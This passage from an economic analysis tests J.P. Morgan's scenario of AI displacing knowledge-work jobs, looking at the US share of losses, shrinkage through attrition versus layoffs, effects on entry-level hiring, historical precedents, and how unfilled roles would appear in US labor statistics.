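The bank, however, expects much of the adjustment to come from unfilled roles. No dismissal law stops an insurer in Munich from leaving a post like Anna's empty after she resigns. Strict rules could even encourage this, because a company that finds dismissals expensive has more reason not to hire someone whose work AI may soon do. So the more the bank relies on unfilled roles, the less it can use dismissal rules to justify a high American share. It could still point out that Americans change jobs more often than most Europeans, which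 gives employers more chances to leave posts empty.

### Work that American companies buy abroad

Suppose the insurer also pays a contractor in Manila, whose 20 employees answer calls from policyholders. The insurer then buys an AI system to take the calls and cancels the contract. The AI company books the revenue in the US and the chips may well be in Wisconsin, but the 20 lost jobs are in the Philippines, so US payrolls don't change. The same thing can happen within one company, as when a New York bank uses AI to shrink its software team in Bangalore.

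This could happen on a large scale, because US companies buy a lot of customer service and IT work from India and the Philippines. *JPMorgan warns 24mn white-collar jobs face AI disruption over 5 years* lists both among the fields where companies might freeze hiring, along with banking, finance and consulting. To send work abroad, a company usually has to write down the procedures and find a way to measure the results, which also makes the work easier to give to AI. Ending a contract is also often simpler than dismissing staff.

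Offshoring has also moved some of the most routine jobs out of the United States. J.P. Morgan Private Bank linked globalization to the loss of more than 6.5 million American manufacturing jobs between 1979 and 2019. Companies have since moved a good deal of office work abroad too, and AI can't displace Americans from jobs that are now done in other countries.

Low pay protects offshore workers to some extent, because an employer wouldn't save money by replacing someone who costs $15,000 a year with AI that costs $50,000. But answering a routine call takes much less computing than settling a disputed claim, so AI may be cheaper than a person for some offshore work, even at Philippine wages.

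Job losses abroad caused by American companies' AI spending could substantially lower the US share. If that spending displaced 16 million jobs and a quarter of them were abroad, the United States would lose 12 million. That would be half the worldwide total rather than two-thirds, even though the US share of the spending hadn't changed. Foreign companies' spending would also displace some American jobs, as when a German manufacturer uses AI instead of hiring consultants in Boston. These losses might not be small, because the United States sells a lot of professional services abroad.

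### Other estimates of American losses

US estimates suggest that the bank's figure of 16 million is high but possible. The consultancy BCG thinks AI could eliminate 10% to 15% of US jobs five years from now, or perhaps later. On its base of 165 million jobs, that is 16.5 million to 25 million, so the bank's figure is just below the range. Goldman Sachs estimates that 6–7% of US workers are at risk of full displacement, according to J.P. Morgan Asset Management's *Is AI really driving an increase in layoffs*. That would be about 10 million to 12 million people on the same base. Both estimates cover all kinds of work, whereas the bank's scenario counts only knowledge work. BCG also expects AI to create some new roles, which its figure doesn't subtract.

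These estimates can make an American loss of 16 million jobs more believable, but they don't support the two-thirds share. Losses that large in the United States would probably come with large losses elsewhere. If knowledge workers in other countries lost jobs at half the American rate, the worldwide total would be about 50 million. At the same rate, it would be more than 80 million. For both of the bank's figures to be right, AI would have to displace more than a fifth of American knowledge workers within five years and hardly affect the 299 million in other countries.

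## How employers shrink without layoffs, and when they cannot

American employers could make much of a cut that large without dismissing anyone, as long as enough people left on their own. The limit comes from simple accounting:

next year's staff = this year's staff − leavers − layoffs + hires

An employer that rules out layoffs can shrink only by hiring fewer people than it loses through attrition. Even if it hires no one, it can shrink no faster than people leave.

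Suppose the insurer has 1,000 employees and 100 of them leave each year, an attrition rate of 10%. To stay the same size, it has to hire 100 people a year. If it hires 55, it shrinks by 4.5%, and if it hires nobody, it shrinks by 10%. To shrink by more than 10% in a year, it has to lay people off.

A small cut in staff therefore means a large cut in hiring. The insurer's employees might barely notice that the company was 4.5% smaller, but applicants would find 45% fewer openings than usual.

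Leaving posts empty is also a slow way to shrink. Even with no hiring, the insurer would need almost five years to shrink by 40%, because fewer people leave each year as the staff gets smaller. An analyst on JPMorgan Chase's July 2026 earnings call recalled that Block, the American payments company, had cut 40% of its workforce and cited advances in AI tools (JPMorgan Chase, 2026). No company with ordinary attrition could make such a cut quickly just by leaving posts empty.

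### JPMorgan's own staff

JPMorgan Chase, the parent of J.P. Morgan Wealth Management, loses roughly 10% of its staff, or 25,000 to 30,000 people, to attrition each year. Chan and Amin report in *Dimon says JPMorgan to hire more for AI, fewer bankers* that its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, expected AI to "reduce our jobs down the road" but thought natural turnover could take care of most of the change. Dimon said this turnover gave the bank room to retrain staff, move them to other work or offer early retirement.

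JPMorgan has a little over 300,000 employees. If it shrank by 4.5% a year, it would lose about 13,500 in the first year, around half the number who leave each year anyway. It could shrink at that rate for five years without layoffs.

BenefitsPRO (2026) describes JPMorgan's total headcount as roughly steady so far, though its makeup has changed. At JPMorgan Chase's *2026 Company Update* (2026), an investor meeting that February, chief financial officer Jeremy Barnum said the bank had added client-facing staff while its operations and support functions shrank. The year before, managers worked under a policy of "living within our means". Barnum said the policy was meant to discourage them from hiring automatically whenever a problem or an opportunity came up, and was not a hiring freeze. For 2026 the bank loosened the policy and budgeted for more technology staff.

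At the same meeting, Dimon said that 150,000 employees used the bank's internal AI platform every week and thought it saved them about four hours each. If they are right, it saves about 600,000 hours a week, equal to the hours of 15,000 full-time employees, or at least half the number who leave the bank in a year. Dimon said the bank could measure such savings but considered them too vague to count as a reduction in headcount.

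Savings like these are hard to turn into layoffs, because an employee who saves four hours a week still has 36 hours of work to do. Like the insurer with its team of ten, the bank could lower its wage bill only by not replacing someone who left. Attrition therefore works much better when AI speeds up part of everyone's job than when it does all of a few people's jobs.

JPMorgan has also made some much deeper cuts. Asked about AI on the July earnings call, Dimon said the bank had reduced jobs by 30% or 40% in "discrete areas" and had offered most of the affected employees jobs elsewhere. He didn't say how large the areas were, how long the cuts took or how many people accepted the offers. The Next Web's *Dimon says AI already eliminated 30 to 40 percent of jobs* (2026) attributes the cuts to AI.

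Attrition alone could not have produced cuts of that size in a year or two. A department of 100 people with 10% annual attrition loses about 10 people a year. To get down to 60 within that year, the bank has to find other work for 30 people or dismiss them. Some may resign rather than take a new job that is in another city or pays less, which makes a forced departure look voluntary.

A company can avoid a layoff by moving an employee to another post, but a job is still lost. If JPMorgan moves an operations clerk into a branch post that it would otherwise have advertised, an outside applicant misses out. The company also needs open posts to move people into. JPMorgan had them because it planned to open more than 160 branches in 2026, but a company that is shrinking everywhere does not.

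Few employers are as well placed as JPMorgan. In a Deloitte survey of 3,235 senior leaders in 24 countries, cited by BenefitsPRO, only 33% said they were redesigning career paths and mobility because of AI. JPMorgan is also growing and very profitable, so its experience mostly shows how the method works in good conditions.

### Why employers would rather wait

Layoffs cost money straight away. Many employers offer severance pay, and an American company that lays off workers usually pays more unemployment insurance tax afterwards. Federal law generally requires employers with 100 or more employees to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff. Layoffs also frighten the people who remain, and the most capable of them can find other jobs most easily.

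Leaving a post empty is also easier to undo than a layoff, which is important while employers are still finding out what AI can do. If the insurer doesn't replace Anna and the AI system makes expensive mistakes, the insurer can advertise her job six months later, whereas it would have to rebuild a department if it had dismissed 100 claims handlers.

Employers also avoid layoffs because of the publicity. In May 2026 Bill Winters, the chief executive of Standard Chartered, said his bank was replacing "lower-value human capital" with technology as it eliminated 8,000 support roles over four years. He later apologized for the wording, according to PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Prioritizing AI Hires Over Bankers*. A bank that instead advertised 2,000 fewer jobs a year might attract no attention.

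At Davos in January, Dimon said that rushing into AI layoffs could set off "civil unrest", and Fortune (2026) reported that he would welcome government bans on replacing masses of workers with AI. A month later he told investors that he hadn't been talking about banning layoffs. His example was a technology that could replace 2 million truck drivers overnight. He suggested phasing it in over five years so that some drivers could retire and others could retrain or relocate.

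But employers that rely on attrition can't choose who leaves or when, and resignations may not come from the departments where AI is most useful. The insurer might lose its best fraud investigator and keep three people whose work the AI system could do.

Competition may also give employers less time to shrink through attrition. Dimon told analysts that customers would get most of the benefit of AI, because JPMorgan's rivals were using it too. If a rival lays off staff and cuts its prices, the insurer may not be able to spend five years shrinking gradually. Employers do prefer attrition, but that preference probably depends on healthy profits and on competitors who are also prepared to wait.

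A fall in headcount doesn't show whether an employer laid people off or left vacancies unfilled. The Next Web's *Wall Street’s six largest banks cut 15,000 jobs* (2026) reports that the banks shed 15,000 employees in the first quarter of 2026. Together they employ roughly a million people, so attrition of 10% a year would have removed about 25,000 in a quarter. The banks could have made the whole reduction by replacing only two in every five leavers, or they could have laid off thousands while still hiring elsewhere.

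### Why the cost falls on people seeking a first job

The insurer's current employees can keep their jobs for years even if it hires no one, but a graduate looking for a first job depends entirely on hiring. Shrinking through attrition therefore protects existing staff and hurts people trying to get in. The Miami Herald interpreted Dimon's plans this way, as a gradual change in who gets a job offer.

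Beginners may lose more than their share of the missing jobs. Suppose the insurer normally fills 60 of its 100 yearly openings with experienced people and 40 with people in their first job. It now hires only 55 people a year. If it still wants 45 experienced people, perhaps because AI has taken over the simple files that beginners used to learn on, it hires only 10 beginners. Total hiring has fallen by 45%, while hiring of beginners has fallen by 75%.

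Employees transferred between departments make the competition even harder. They already know the company, and managers may have promised to consider them first.

Experienced workers who lose their jobs can suffer more than beginners who are never hired. A claims handler who loses her job at 50 may have a mortgage and skills that no other employer wants, while a 22-year-old who can't become a claims handler may still train as a nurse. Attrition spreads the harm across many young people.

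### Sixteen million jobs and the number of leavers

If two-thirds of the losses fell in the US, the country would lose about 3.2 million knowledge-work jobs a year, or 4.5% of the 71 million it started with. With annual attrition of 10%, 7.1 million knowledge workers would leave their employers in the first year, and employers would have to keep 45% of those posts empty to avoid layoffs. With attrition of 5%, that share would rise to 90%.

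The table shows the share of departing workers whom employers would have to leave unreplaced in the first year. A share above 100% means that attrition isn't enough, even if nobody hires.

| US losses over five years | Where they fall | Jobs lost in the first year, as a share of jobs there | Leavers not replaced, at 10% attrition | Leavers not replaced, at 5% attrition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 million | Evenly across 71 million jobs | 2.3% | 23% | 45% |
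| 8 million | In half of those jobs | 4.5% | 45% | 90% |
| 16 million | Evenly across 71 million jobs | 4.5% | 45% | 90% |
| 16 million | In half of those jobs | 9.0% | 90% | 180% |
| 16 million | In one-third of those jobs | 13.5% | 135% | 270% |

AI will not affect every kind of knowledge work equally, so the rows with uneven losses are more realistic than the averages. A hospital can't use a resignation in its legal department to avoid laying off a medical coder, unless the coder can do legal work. If most of the 16 million job losses in the bank's scenario fell on a third of knowledge jobs, employers could not avoid layoffs in the first year.

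Whether employers can avoid layoffs also depends on timing. If the number of newly displaced jobs doubled every year instead of staying level, about 8.3 million of the 16 million would disappear in the fifth year. By then about 63 million knowledge jobs would remain, and at 10% attrition 6.3 million people would leave them that year. Employers would have to lay off about 2 million more, even if they had stopped hiring.

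The right attrition rate is hard to choose, but JPMorgan's 10% looks a little low for an American employer, judging by how many people quit. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Table 4. Quits levels and rates by industry and region, seasonally adjusted* (2026) shows that 1.0% of employees in finance and insurance quit in August 2026, along with 1.1% in the information industry and 2.1% in professional and business services. Over a year those rates come to about 12%, 13% and 25%, not counting retirements and deaths.

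But the yearly totals overstate how many posts an employer can close. If three people in a row take and quit the same call-center job within a year, that counts as three quits, but the employer can close the post only once. The professional and business services sector also includes temporary staff, cleaners and security guards, who change jobs often and are not knowledge workers. For lawyers, accountants and programmers, 10% is a fair working assumption when other employers are hiring.

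### When everyone stops hiring

That last condition matters because most people who quit do so to take another job. An employer that plans to shrink through attrition therefore relies on other employers to hire its staff. Anna left the insurer because a bank had offered her a better job. If the bank had also decided to leave posts empty, she would have stayed, and the insurer would have had no post to close.

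Moves between employers, such as Anna's from the insurer to the bank, don't change the number of knowledge workers in the country. Without layoffs, that number can fall only if more people leave knowledge work than enter it.

A rough calculation shows how tight this limit is. If careers last 40 years and workers' ages are evenly spread, about 2.5% of knowledge workers, or 1.8 million people, retire each year. If employers would also have added 1% more knowledge jobs each year without AI, or 0.7 million, then 2.5 million people would normally start knowledge work each year.

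If the US share of losses is one-third, AI displaces 1.6 million jobs a year, and employers can avoid layoffs by taking on 0.9 million newcomers instead of 2.5 million. If the share is one-half, they can take on only 0.1 million. If it is two-thirds, AI displaces 3.2 million jobs a year, and even with no newcomers, employers would have to push about 0.7 million existing workers a year out of knowledge work.

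No country would stop hiring graduates completely. If newcomers still got half the usual number of jobs, unfilled roles would account for 1.25 million of the 3.2 million jobs displaced each year, or about 40%. The other 60% would be jobs that people already held. Some knowledge workers change occupation by choice or stop work to raise children, which would slightly reduce the need for layoffs, though others return to work or move into knowledge work.

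J.P. Morgan said "much" of the adjustment could come from unfilled roles, so it allowed for some layoffs. Still, relying mostly on unfilled roles fits poorly with the US taking two-thirds of the losses. It is far more plausible if the US share is one-third, which the earlier points about pay and adoption also make easier to defend.

The quits rate, the percentage of employees who quit in a month, shows how much attrition can change. Quits made up about 60% of the 62.8 million separations in 2025, which also include layoffs, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey News Release* (2026). The yearly averages below come from the Bureau's *Table 22. Annual average quits rates by industry and region*, and the October figure comes from Irwin's *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* (2026).

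| Period | Employees who quit in a month |
|---|---|
| 2022 average | 2.8% |
| 2023 average | 2.4% |
| 2024 average | 2.1% |
| 2025 average | 2.0% |
| August 2026 | 1.9% |
| October 2026 | 2.1% |

An employer with 1,000 staff could expect about 336 people to quit in a year at the 2022 rate, and 240 at the 2025 rate. If it had planned its staffing around the 2022 rate, it would have had nearly 100 fewer posts to leave empty than expected.

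Indeed Hiring Lab (2026), the research arm of the job site Indeed, explains the low quit rate much as we explained Anna's case. People tend to quit when they think they can find something better, and many evidently don't think they can. AI is unlikely to be the main cause. Quits were exceptionally high in early 2022, when employers were competing for staff after the pandemic, and most of the fall came in 2023 and 2024. The long-run average is also about 2%, according to YCharts' *US Quits Rate* (2026), so recent rates are low mainly by comparison with that boom.

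Quitting has declined somewhat in white-collar industries relative to other industries. Between August 2025 and August 2026 the quits rate fell from 1.2% to 1.0% in finance and insurance and from 2.5% to 2.1% in professional and business services, while in retail it rose from 2.4% to 3.0%. This is consistent with office workers in particular having fewer jobs to move to. But single months are erratic, and the overall quits rate recovered in the autumn. Irwin also reports that job openings rose in finance and professional services in October, which doesn't suggest that employers there had stopped hiring.

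### How earlier jobs disappeared

The best evidence on how shrinking employers behave comes from *Labor Market Flows in the Cross Section and Over Time* (Davis, Faberman and Haltiwanger, 2012). Using individual responses to the government's monthly turnover survey, which then covered about 16,000 workplaces, they grouped workplaces by how fast they were growing or shrinking and compared hires, quits and layoffs across the groups.

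Workplaces that shrank slightly did so largely through quits, while severe cuts came mostly through layoffs. Many shrinking workplaces also kept hiring, presumably because they needed to replace some of the people who left. When the economy was weak, shrinking workplaces had fewer quits and used layoffs more.

A loss of 4.5% a year is less than 0.4% a month, which is well within the range where quits are usually enough. The averages in J.P. Morgan's scenario are therefore consistent with how employers normally shrink, but cuts of 30% or 40% in a single department are not. However, the study covers workplaces that shrank for many reasons, and most of those workplaces could count on other employers to hire the people who left.

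A second study, *The Micro and Macro of Disappearing Routine Jobs* (Cortes, Jaimovich and colleagues, 2014), followed workers instead of employers to find out how the United States had lost so many routine jobs. These jobs, such as clerical and production work, follow set procedures that machines and software can carry out. The study used the Current Population Survey, which covers about 60,000 households a month and interviews the same household several months in a row, so the researchers could see who moved into and out of routine jobs.

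They found that three changes explained most of the decline. Unemployed people became less likely to find routine jobs, and so did people who had been outside the labor force, such as students. People in routine jobs also became more likely to leave the labor force. The behavior of young people mattered most. A higher rate of job loss among existing workers was not one of the main causes.

The most direct support for J.P. Morgan's claim in the older research is that a whole class of jobs shrank over decades mainly because fewer people entered it. But that decline took much longer than five years. If an occupation shrinks by 1% a year, retirements can cover the whole decline, but they can't if it shrinks by 4.5% a year.

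The job of telephone operator disappeared faster. In the early twentieth century, operators connected calls by hand, and the job was among the most common for young American women. Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T installed mechanical switching in more than half of the US telephone network. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) compared cities that changed over at different times and used linked census records to follow individual operators for a decade.

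Telephone companies were in a good position to cut operator jobs through attrition. Turnover was high, since many operators left when they married, and the companies planned each switch to dial telephones well ahead. They often used temporary staff to fill jobs that would soon disappear. But most operator jobs in a city went once it switched to dial, and attrition didn't protect every operator. Ten years later, former operators were more likely than similar women to be in lower-paid work or not working at all.

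Feigenbaum and Gross found no fall in overall employment among young women who reached working age after the change, because clerical and service jobs grew enough to replace the operator jobs. Existing operators suffered more than these newcomers, the reverse of what one would expect from a hiring freeze.

The difference probably has two causes. A city's telephone exchange changed over almost at once, so operators had little time to leave gradually. Also, only one occupation disappeared, while offices were hiring more typists and clerks. AI could affect many office jobs at the same time, leaving today's graduates with fewer alternatives than the young women of the 1930s had. Whether they would find enough work outside offices is uncertain.

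### What a recession would change

All this assumes that employers can choose their pace. Jaimovich and Siu (2012), in *Job Polarization and Jobless Recoveries*, compared employment by occupation with the dates of US recessions. They found that about nine-tenths of the routine jobs lost since the mid-1980s disappeared during a recession or within a year of one. After each of these recessions, output recovered but routine employment didn't, and this accounted for the weak recovery in total employment.

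Part of that pattern has nothing to do with technology. Many routine jobs are in construction and manufacturing, where employers always cut heavily in a recession. This can explain the timing of the losses, but not why the jobs did not return.

The finding also fits the evidence that fewer people were entering routine jobs. Employers have always laid off routine workers in recessions. In earlier decades, they hired them again when demand recovered, but more recently they reorganized the work, bought new equipment and left the posts empty. The lack of hiring after the layoffs made the losses permanent.

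Attrition would be least useful in a recession, when fewer people quit. The number of Americans quitting fell to a record low of 1.56 million in August 2009, according to Trading Economics (2026). It was 3.3 million in October 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover Summary* (2026). If a recession halved knowledge workers' attrition from 10% to 5%, employers would have to leave 90% of vacated jobs unfilled to shrink by 4.5% a year without layoffs. They would also be short of money and less willing to wait for people to leave.

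In August 2025 Murat Tasci, a senior US economist at J.P. Morgan, made a version of this argument when he warned that employers might use the next recession to replace knowledge workers on a large scale (Ma, 2025, *This unprecedented shift in unemployment suggests AI could strand white-collar knowledge workers*). He noted that scientists, engineers, designers and lawyers have usually come through recessions well, and that their employment has often led the recovery. He thought AI could change that, and that a weak recovery in their jobs could hold back the whole labor market.

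His argument has higher stakes than earlier recessions would suggest, because these occupations make up nearly 45% of US employment, up from 30% in the early 1980s. The bank's count of 71 million knowledge workers implies a similar share.

Tasci's evidence that the change had begun was weaker. He called it "ominous" that, for the first time, the unemployed included more people from these occupations than from manual service jobs such as food preparation and personal care. But a group that grows from 30% to 45% of all workers will tend to make up more of the unemployed even if each member's risk stays the same. A better test would be whether the group's unemployment rate had risen compared with everyone else's.

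Tasci expected the damage to come in a downturn, and the United States has not had a recession since he wrote, so his warning remains untested. Irwin puts the layoff rate for October 2026 at 1%, near its historic low. That rate is equally consistent with J.P. Morgan's idea of a quiet adjustment and with Tasci's view, so a few calm years wouldn't settle which of them was right.

A recession would also make it harder to distinguish unfilled roles from layoffs. Suppose the insurer loses customers and lays off 50 claims handlers because it has too few claims to process. Two years later the customers return, but its AI system can now handle the extra claims, so it never advertises the 50 jobs. By J.P. Morgan's reasoning these are roles left unfilled because of AI, even though 50 people lost their jobs in the recession.

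## How missing hires would appear in US labor statistics

No regular US statistic counts unfilled roles. The government and private firms count jobs, hires, advertised posts, layoffs and people looking for work, and an unfilled role affects these numbers only indirectly. The graduate who would have replaced Anna at the insurer may not appear in any of these counts, although someone who loses a job can appear in several.

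That graduate, here called Ben, is 22. The insurer would have hired him as a claims handler if it had not given Anna's work to the AI system.

The table gives the latest figures for four of the main series. The October figures come from Newsroom America's *US Job Openings Hold Steady at 7.7 Million in October* (2026) and Irwin. The November figures come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026), except the announced job cuts, which come from Blumenfeld's *Challenger Report* (2026).

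| Source | Latest figures | Effect of an unfilled role |
|---|---|---|
| Survey of job openings and turnover | October: 7.7 million openings, 5.4 million hires, layoff rate of 1.0% | Fewer openings and hires, no extra layoffs |
| Employer payroll survey | November: 6,000 fewer jobs than in October | One job fewer, unless the applicant finds other work |
| Household survey | November: unemployment rate of 4.0%, 105.3 million people outside the labor force | Depends on what the applicant does next |
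| Challenger's count of announced cuts | November: 75,321 | Usually none |

### Openings, hires and layoffs

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' monthly turnover survey now covers around 20,000 workplaces, according to the St. Louis Fed's FRED Blog. Employers report how many people they hired during the month, how many left and why, and how many jobs were open at the end of it. A job counts as open only if the employer is recruiting from outside and the work could start within 30 days.

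When Anna quits and the insurer doesn't replace her, the survey records a quit but no opening or hire afterward. When the insurer drops its planned eleventh post, the survey records nothing. If many employers did the same, hires and openings would fall while layoffs stayed flat.

High interest rates can produce the same pattern, because employers put off expanding. The survey doesn't record why employers aren't hiring. It also sorts jobs by industry rather than occupation, so an insurer's programmers and receptionists both count under finance and insurance.

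US job openings rose by 214,000 in October, to 4.6% of all filled and open posts. That share was at a low of 4.0% in December 2025 and a peak of 7.5% in March 2022. Irwin reports 162,000 more openings in finance and insurance and 108,000 more in professional and business services. Those two gains add up to more than the net increase, so openings elsewhere must have fallen.

The hires rate stayed at 3.4% even though employers were advertising more jobs. They may hire in later months, or they may be in no hurry. The layoff rate was 1.0%, lower than the 1.2% that the Bureau of Labor Statistics first published for October 2025.

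### Jobs on the payroll

The headline figure for jobs gained or lost each month comes from a much larger survey. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Situation Technical Note* describes a sample of about 119,000 businesses and government agencies, which have 622,000 worksites and about 26% of all payroll jobs. The Bureau counts everyone who received pay for any part of the pay period that includes the 12th of the month.

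If the insurer leaves Anna's post empty, payrolls are one job lower than they would have been. If Ben then gets a newly created job in a restaurant, the difference disappears. If he takes two new part-time jobs, the payroll survey counts both, and payrolls end up one job higher than if the insurer had hired him. If he goes freelance, he isn't counted, because the survey leaves out most self-employed people.

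So the total can look healthy while graduates fail to get the jobs they trained for. The figures for separate industries are more useful. In the year to September 2026, the information industry, which includes software publishing, lost 120,000 jobs, three times the margin of error in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment by industry, monthly changes, with confidence intervals*. Financial activities lost 107,000, while professional and business services gained 123,000. These figures show which industries lost jobs, but not why they lost them or how many jobs there would have been without AI.

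The payroll survey also covers hours and pay. J.P. Morgan Wealth Management recommended watching both because employers that need less work can cut hours or hold down pay before they cut staff. In November the average workweek was unchanged at 34.4 hours. Hourly pay was up 3.0% from a year earlier, but *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) puts inflation at 3.7%, so an hour's pay bought less than it had a year earlier.

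The Bureau of Labor Statistics can't quickly add new companies to its sample, so it estimates their contribution to job growth, partly with a model based on the past five years of data. If new companies now start with fewer people because AI does some of the work, the model would overstate job growth until the Bureau made its yearly correction.

### What happens to the applicant

The household survey (the Current Population Survey) counts people instead of jobs. It classifies Ben by what he does when the insurer doesn't advertise Anna's post.

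When an insurer leaves a role unfilled, the graduate it would have hired is counted as unemployed if he looks for other work. The Bureau of Labor Statistics classes him as a new entrant if he has never had a job, but as a re-entrant if he worked before or during college, so the number of new entrants understates how many graduates are looking. After 27 weeks, he is counted as long-term unemployed. If he stops looking and starts a master's degree, he is counted as outside the labor force. If he takes a restaurant job, he is counted as employed, just as he would have been at the insurer.

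A large number of missing hires should produce more new entrants and re-entrants among the unemployed, longer job searches, and more people outside the labor force who want a job. In November, 1.9 million people had been unemployed for 27 weeks or more, or 28% of the unemployed. Another 5.5 million were outside the labor force but wanted a job, 547,000 fewer than in October. They included 328,000 "discouraged workers", who had stopped looking because they believed there were no jobs for them. The number of discouraged workers also fell, by 120,000.

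Some people who weren't hired would take a part-time job while they waited for a better one. In November, 4.5 million people worked part time but wanted full-time work, 384,000 fewer than in October. If missing hires were leaving more people without full-time work, that number would probably have risen, though one month's change doesn't prove much.

The unemployment rate for people with a bachelor's degree or more looks even better, falling from 2.9% to 2.4% in a year. But it covers only people aged 25 and over, so it leaves out Ben and most other new graduates.

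### Benefit claims, layoff notices and announced cuts

New claims for unemployment benefits come out every week, which makes them one of the fastest signs of rising layoffs, but they are nearly useless for finding unfilled roles. To claim, people generally need recent earnings and must have lost a job through no fault of their own. These rules would generally exclude both Ben, who has no job to lose, and Anna, who left hers by choice.

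Slower hiring can raise the number of people who continue to claim, because laid-off workers stay on benefits longer. But most states pay benefits for no more than 26 weeks, so the people who search longest eventually drop out of this count too. The unemployment rate still includes them, because the Bureau classes people as unemployed if they are available and have looked for work in the past four weeks, whether or not they receive benefits.

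CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026) describes a bill from Senator Ron Wyden that would double the duration of unemployment benefits to 52 weeks if the unemployment rate jumped. A hiring slowdown that pushed people out of the labor force, rather than into unemployment, might never trigger the extension.

Layoff notices also leave out some lost jobs. The federal rules mostly exclude cuts of fewer than 50 people at one site, and the insurer can leave any number of posts empty after resignations without notifying the government.

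Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find jobs, counts the job cuts that employers announce. Its November total was 71% higher than October's, but employers had announced 692,510 cuts so far that year, 41% fewer than in the same months of 2025, and their hiring plans were up 36%.

CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026) reports that employers blamed AI for 20,992 of the November cuts (28%) and 142,393 of those since January (21%). In late 2025, J.P. Morgan Asset Management had put AI's share of that year's cuts below 5%. The November cuts also came from a wider range of companies. According to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026), Challenger's chief revenue officer noted that consumer goods makers and insurers were now citing AI. Insurers announced 5,711 cuts, their most in any month on record.

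Counts of announced job cuts cover only a small part of the labor market. At a layoff rate of 1%, employers dismiss about 1.6 million people a month, more than 20 times the number of cuts they announced in November. Employers also choose which reason to give for cuts, and investors may prefer AI to weak sales as an explanation.

Announced cuts can include some roles that employers leave unfilled. Procter & Gamble said in November that it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. Over about four years, the company could make much of that reduction by not replacing people who leave. If Challenger counted the whole plan in November, its figure for that month includes jobs that employees will leave years from now.

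### Job advertisements and private payroll records

Job advertisements come closest to recording the insurer's decision, since the insurer would normally have advertised Anna's job on a job site but now hasn't. Advertisements also give the job title and the experience required, so a researcher can check whether insurers are advertising for fewer junior claims handlers but as many senior ones. The government's turnover survey can't show this difference.

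The number of job ads is only a rough guide to the number of openings. One ad may cover 20 openings, and some employers leave ads up for jobs they don't intend to fill soon. Others recruit on campus or promote their own staff without advertising. A job site's total can also change just because the site has gained or lost customers.

Private payroll records are better for studying beginners. Companies such as ADP pay staff on behalf of many employers, and their records can show each worker's age, job title and employer month by month. A researcher can use them to check whether the same group of insurers employs fewer 22-year-old claims handlers than two years ago, even if none has announced a cut. Economists have therefore used such records to study young workers in jobs highly exposed to AI.

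Payroll companies hold records only for their own clients, who may not be typical. The records also can't show how many people insurers would have hired without AI. Researchers have to estimate that number by comparing, for example, junior claims handlers with junior nurses, and the comparison may mislead if something other than AI has changed in insurance or health care.

### The size of the losses against the noise

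Whether anyone would notice the losses in J.P. Morgan's scenario depends heavily on the US share. If two-thirds of the 24 million jobs are American, AI displaces about 267,000 US jobs a month for five years. If the share is 19%, in line with the number of American knowledge workers, it displaces about 77,000. If all of these are unfilled roles and nobody affected finds other work, monthly US job growth would be lower by the same number.

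American employers hire 5.4 million people a month, so the larger loss would reduce hires by 4.9% and the smaller one by 1.4%. The larger loss would lower the hires rate from 3.4% to about 3.2%. The smaller one would lower it by 0.05 percentage points, which might not change the published figure.

The fall in hires would also happen only once. An insurer that cut hiring from 100 people a year to 55 will still hire about 55 next year, which will seem normal to anyone who looks only at recent figures. But the gap in payrolls grows every month. The margins of error in this table are the Bureau's, at a 90% confidence level.

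| Time since the losses began | Jobs missing, two-thirds US share | Jobs missing, 19% US share | Margin of error on the change in payrolls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 267,000 | 77,000 | ±122,000 |
| 3 months | 800,000 | 230,000 | ±169,000 |
| 6 months | 1.6 million | 460,000 | ±215,000 |
| 12 months | 3.2 million | 920,000 | ±281,000 |

The larger loss is more than twice the margin of error in the first month. The smaller loss is well within the margin at first but exceeds it after three months, so sampling error alone would not hide it for long.

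Nobody knows how many jobs there would have been without AI. ABC News' *US job openings rose to 7.7 million in October* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that employers added an average of 9,700 jobs a month in 2025 and 86,000 a month in the first ten months of 2026. It attributes the weak 2025 figure to high interest rates and uncertainty over trade policy. The two averages differ by about 76,000 jobs a month, almost exactly the size of the smaller loss, 77,000 a month. If AI had begun to displace that many jobs during 2026, an economist looking only at total payrolls might well have blamed interest rates.

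Forecasters can't supply a precise baseline either. They expected a gain of about 90,000 jobs in November and were off by about 96,000, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). Revisions lowered job growth for September and October by a combined 78,000.

Seasonal adjustment adds more uncertainty. Nevada Workforce's *US Economic Summary* shows payrolls falling by 1.1 million in July 2026, to 158.6 million, before seasonal adjustment. Much of the usual summer drop comes from schools. The Bureau has to estimate how much of such a drop is normal, and an error of one-tenth, or about 110,000 jobs, would be larger than the smaller monthly loss.

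The yearly corrections can be even larger. Once a year the Bureau checks its estimates against employers' unemployment insurance records, which cover nearly all payroll jobs. In February 2026 it lowered its count for March 2025 by 898,000, nearly a full year of losses at the 19% share (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Employment Situation Summary*, 2026). It also cut its estimate of job growth for 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000. The March 2025 correction was about 0.5% of payrolls, compared with an average of 0.2% over the previous ten years.

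Losses of 267,000 a month would still be visible in these statistics. Payrolls grew by an average of 67,000 a month in the year before November. If AI had reduced that growth by 267,000 jobs a month, payrolls would have fallen by 200,000 a month, or 2.4 million in a year. If everyone affected had kept looking for work, the unemployment rate would have risen by about 1.9 percentage points. If they had all stopped looking, the share of the population in the labor force would have fallen by about 1.2 points, more than three times the smallest yearly fall the Bureau would call statistically significant.

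With losses of 77,000 a month, payrolls would have been almost flat, much as they were in 2025. If everyone affected had kept looking for work, the unemployment rate would have risen by about half a percentage point, which could be mistaken for an ordinary slowdown. If they had all stopped looking, the labor force participation rate would have fallen by about 0.3 percentage points, slightly too little to be statistically significant.

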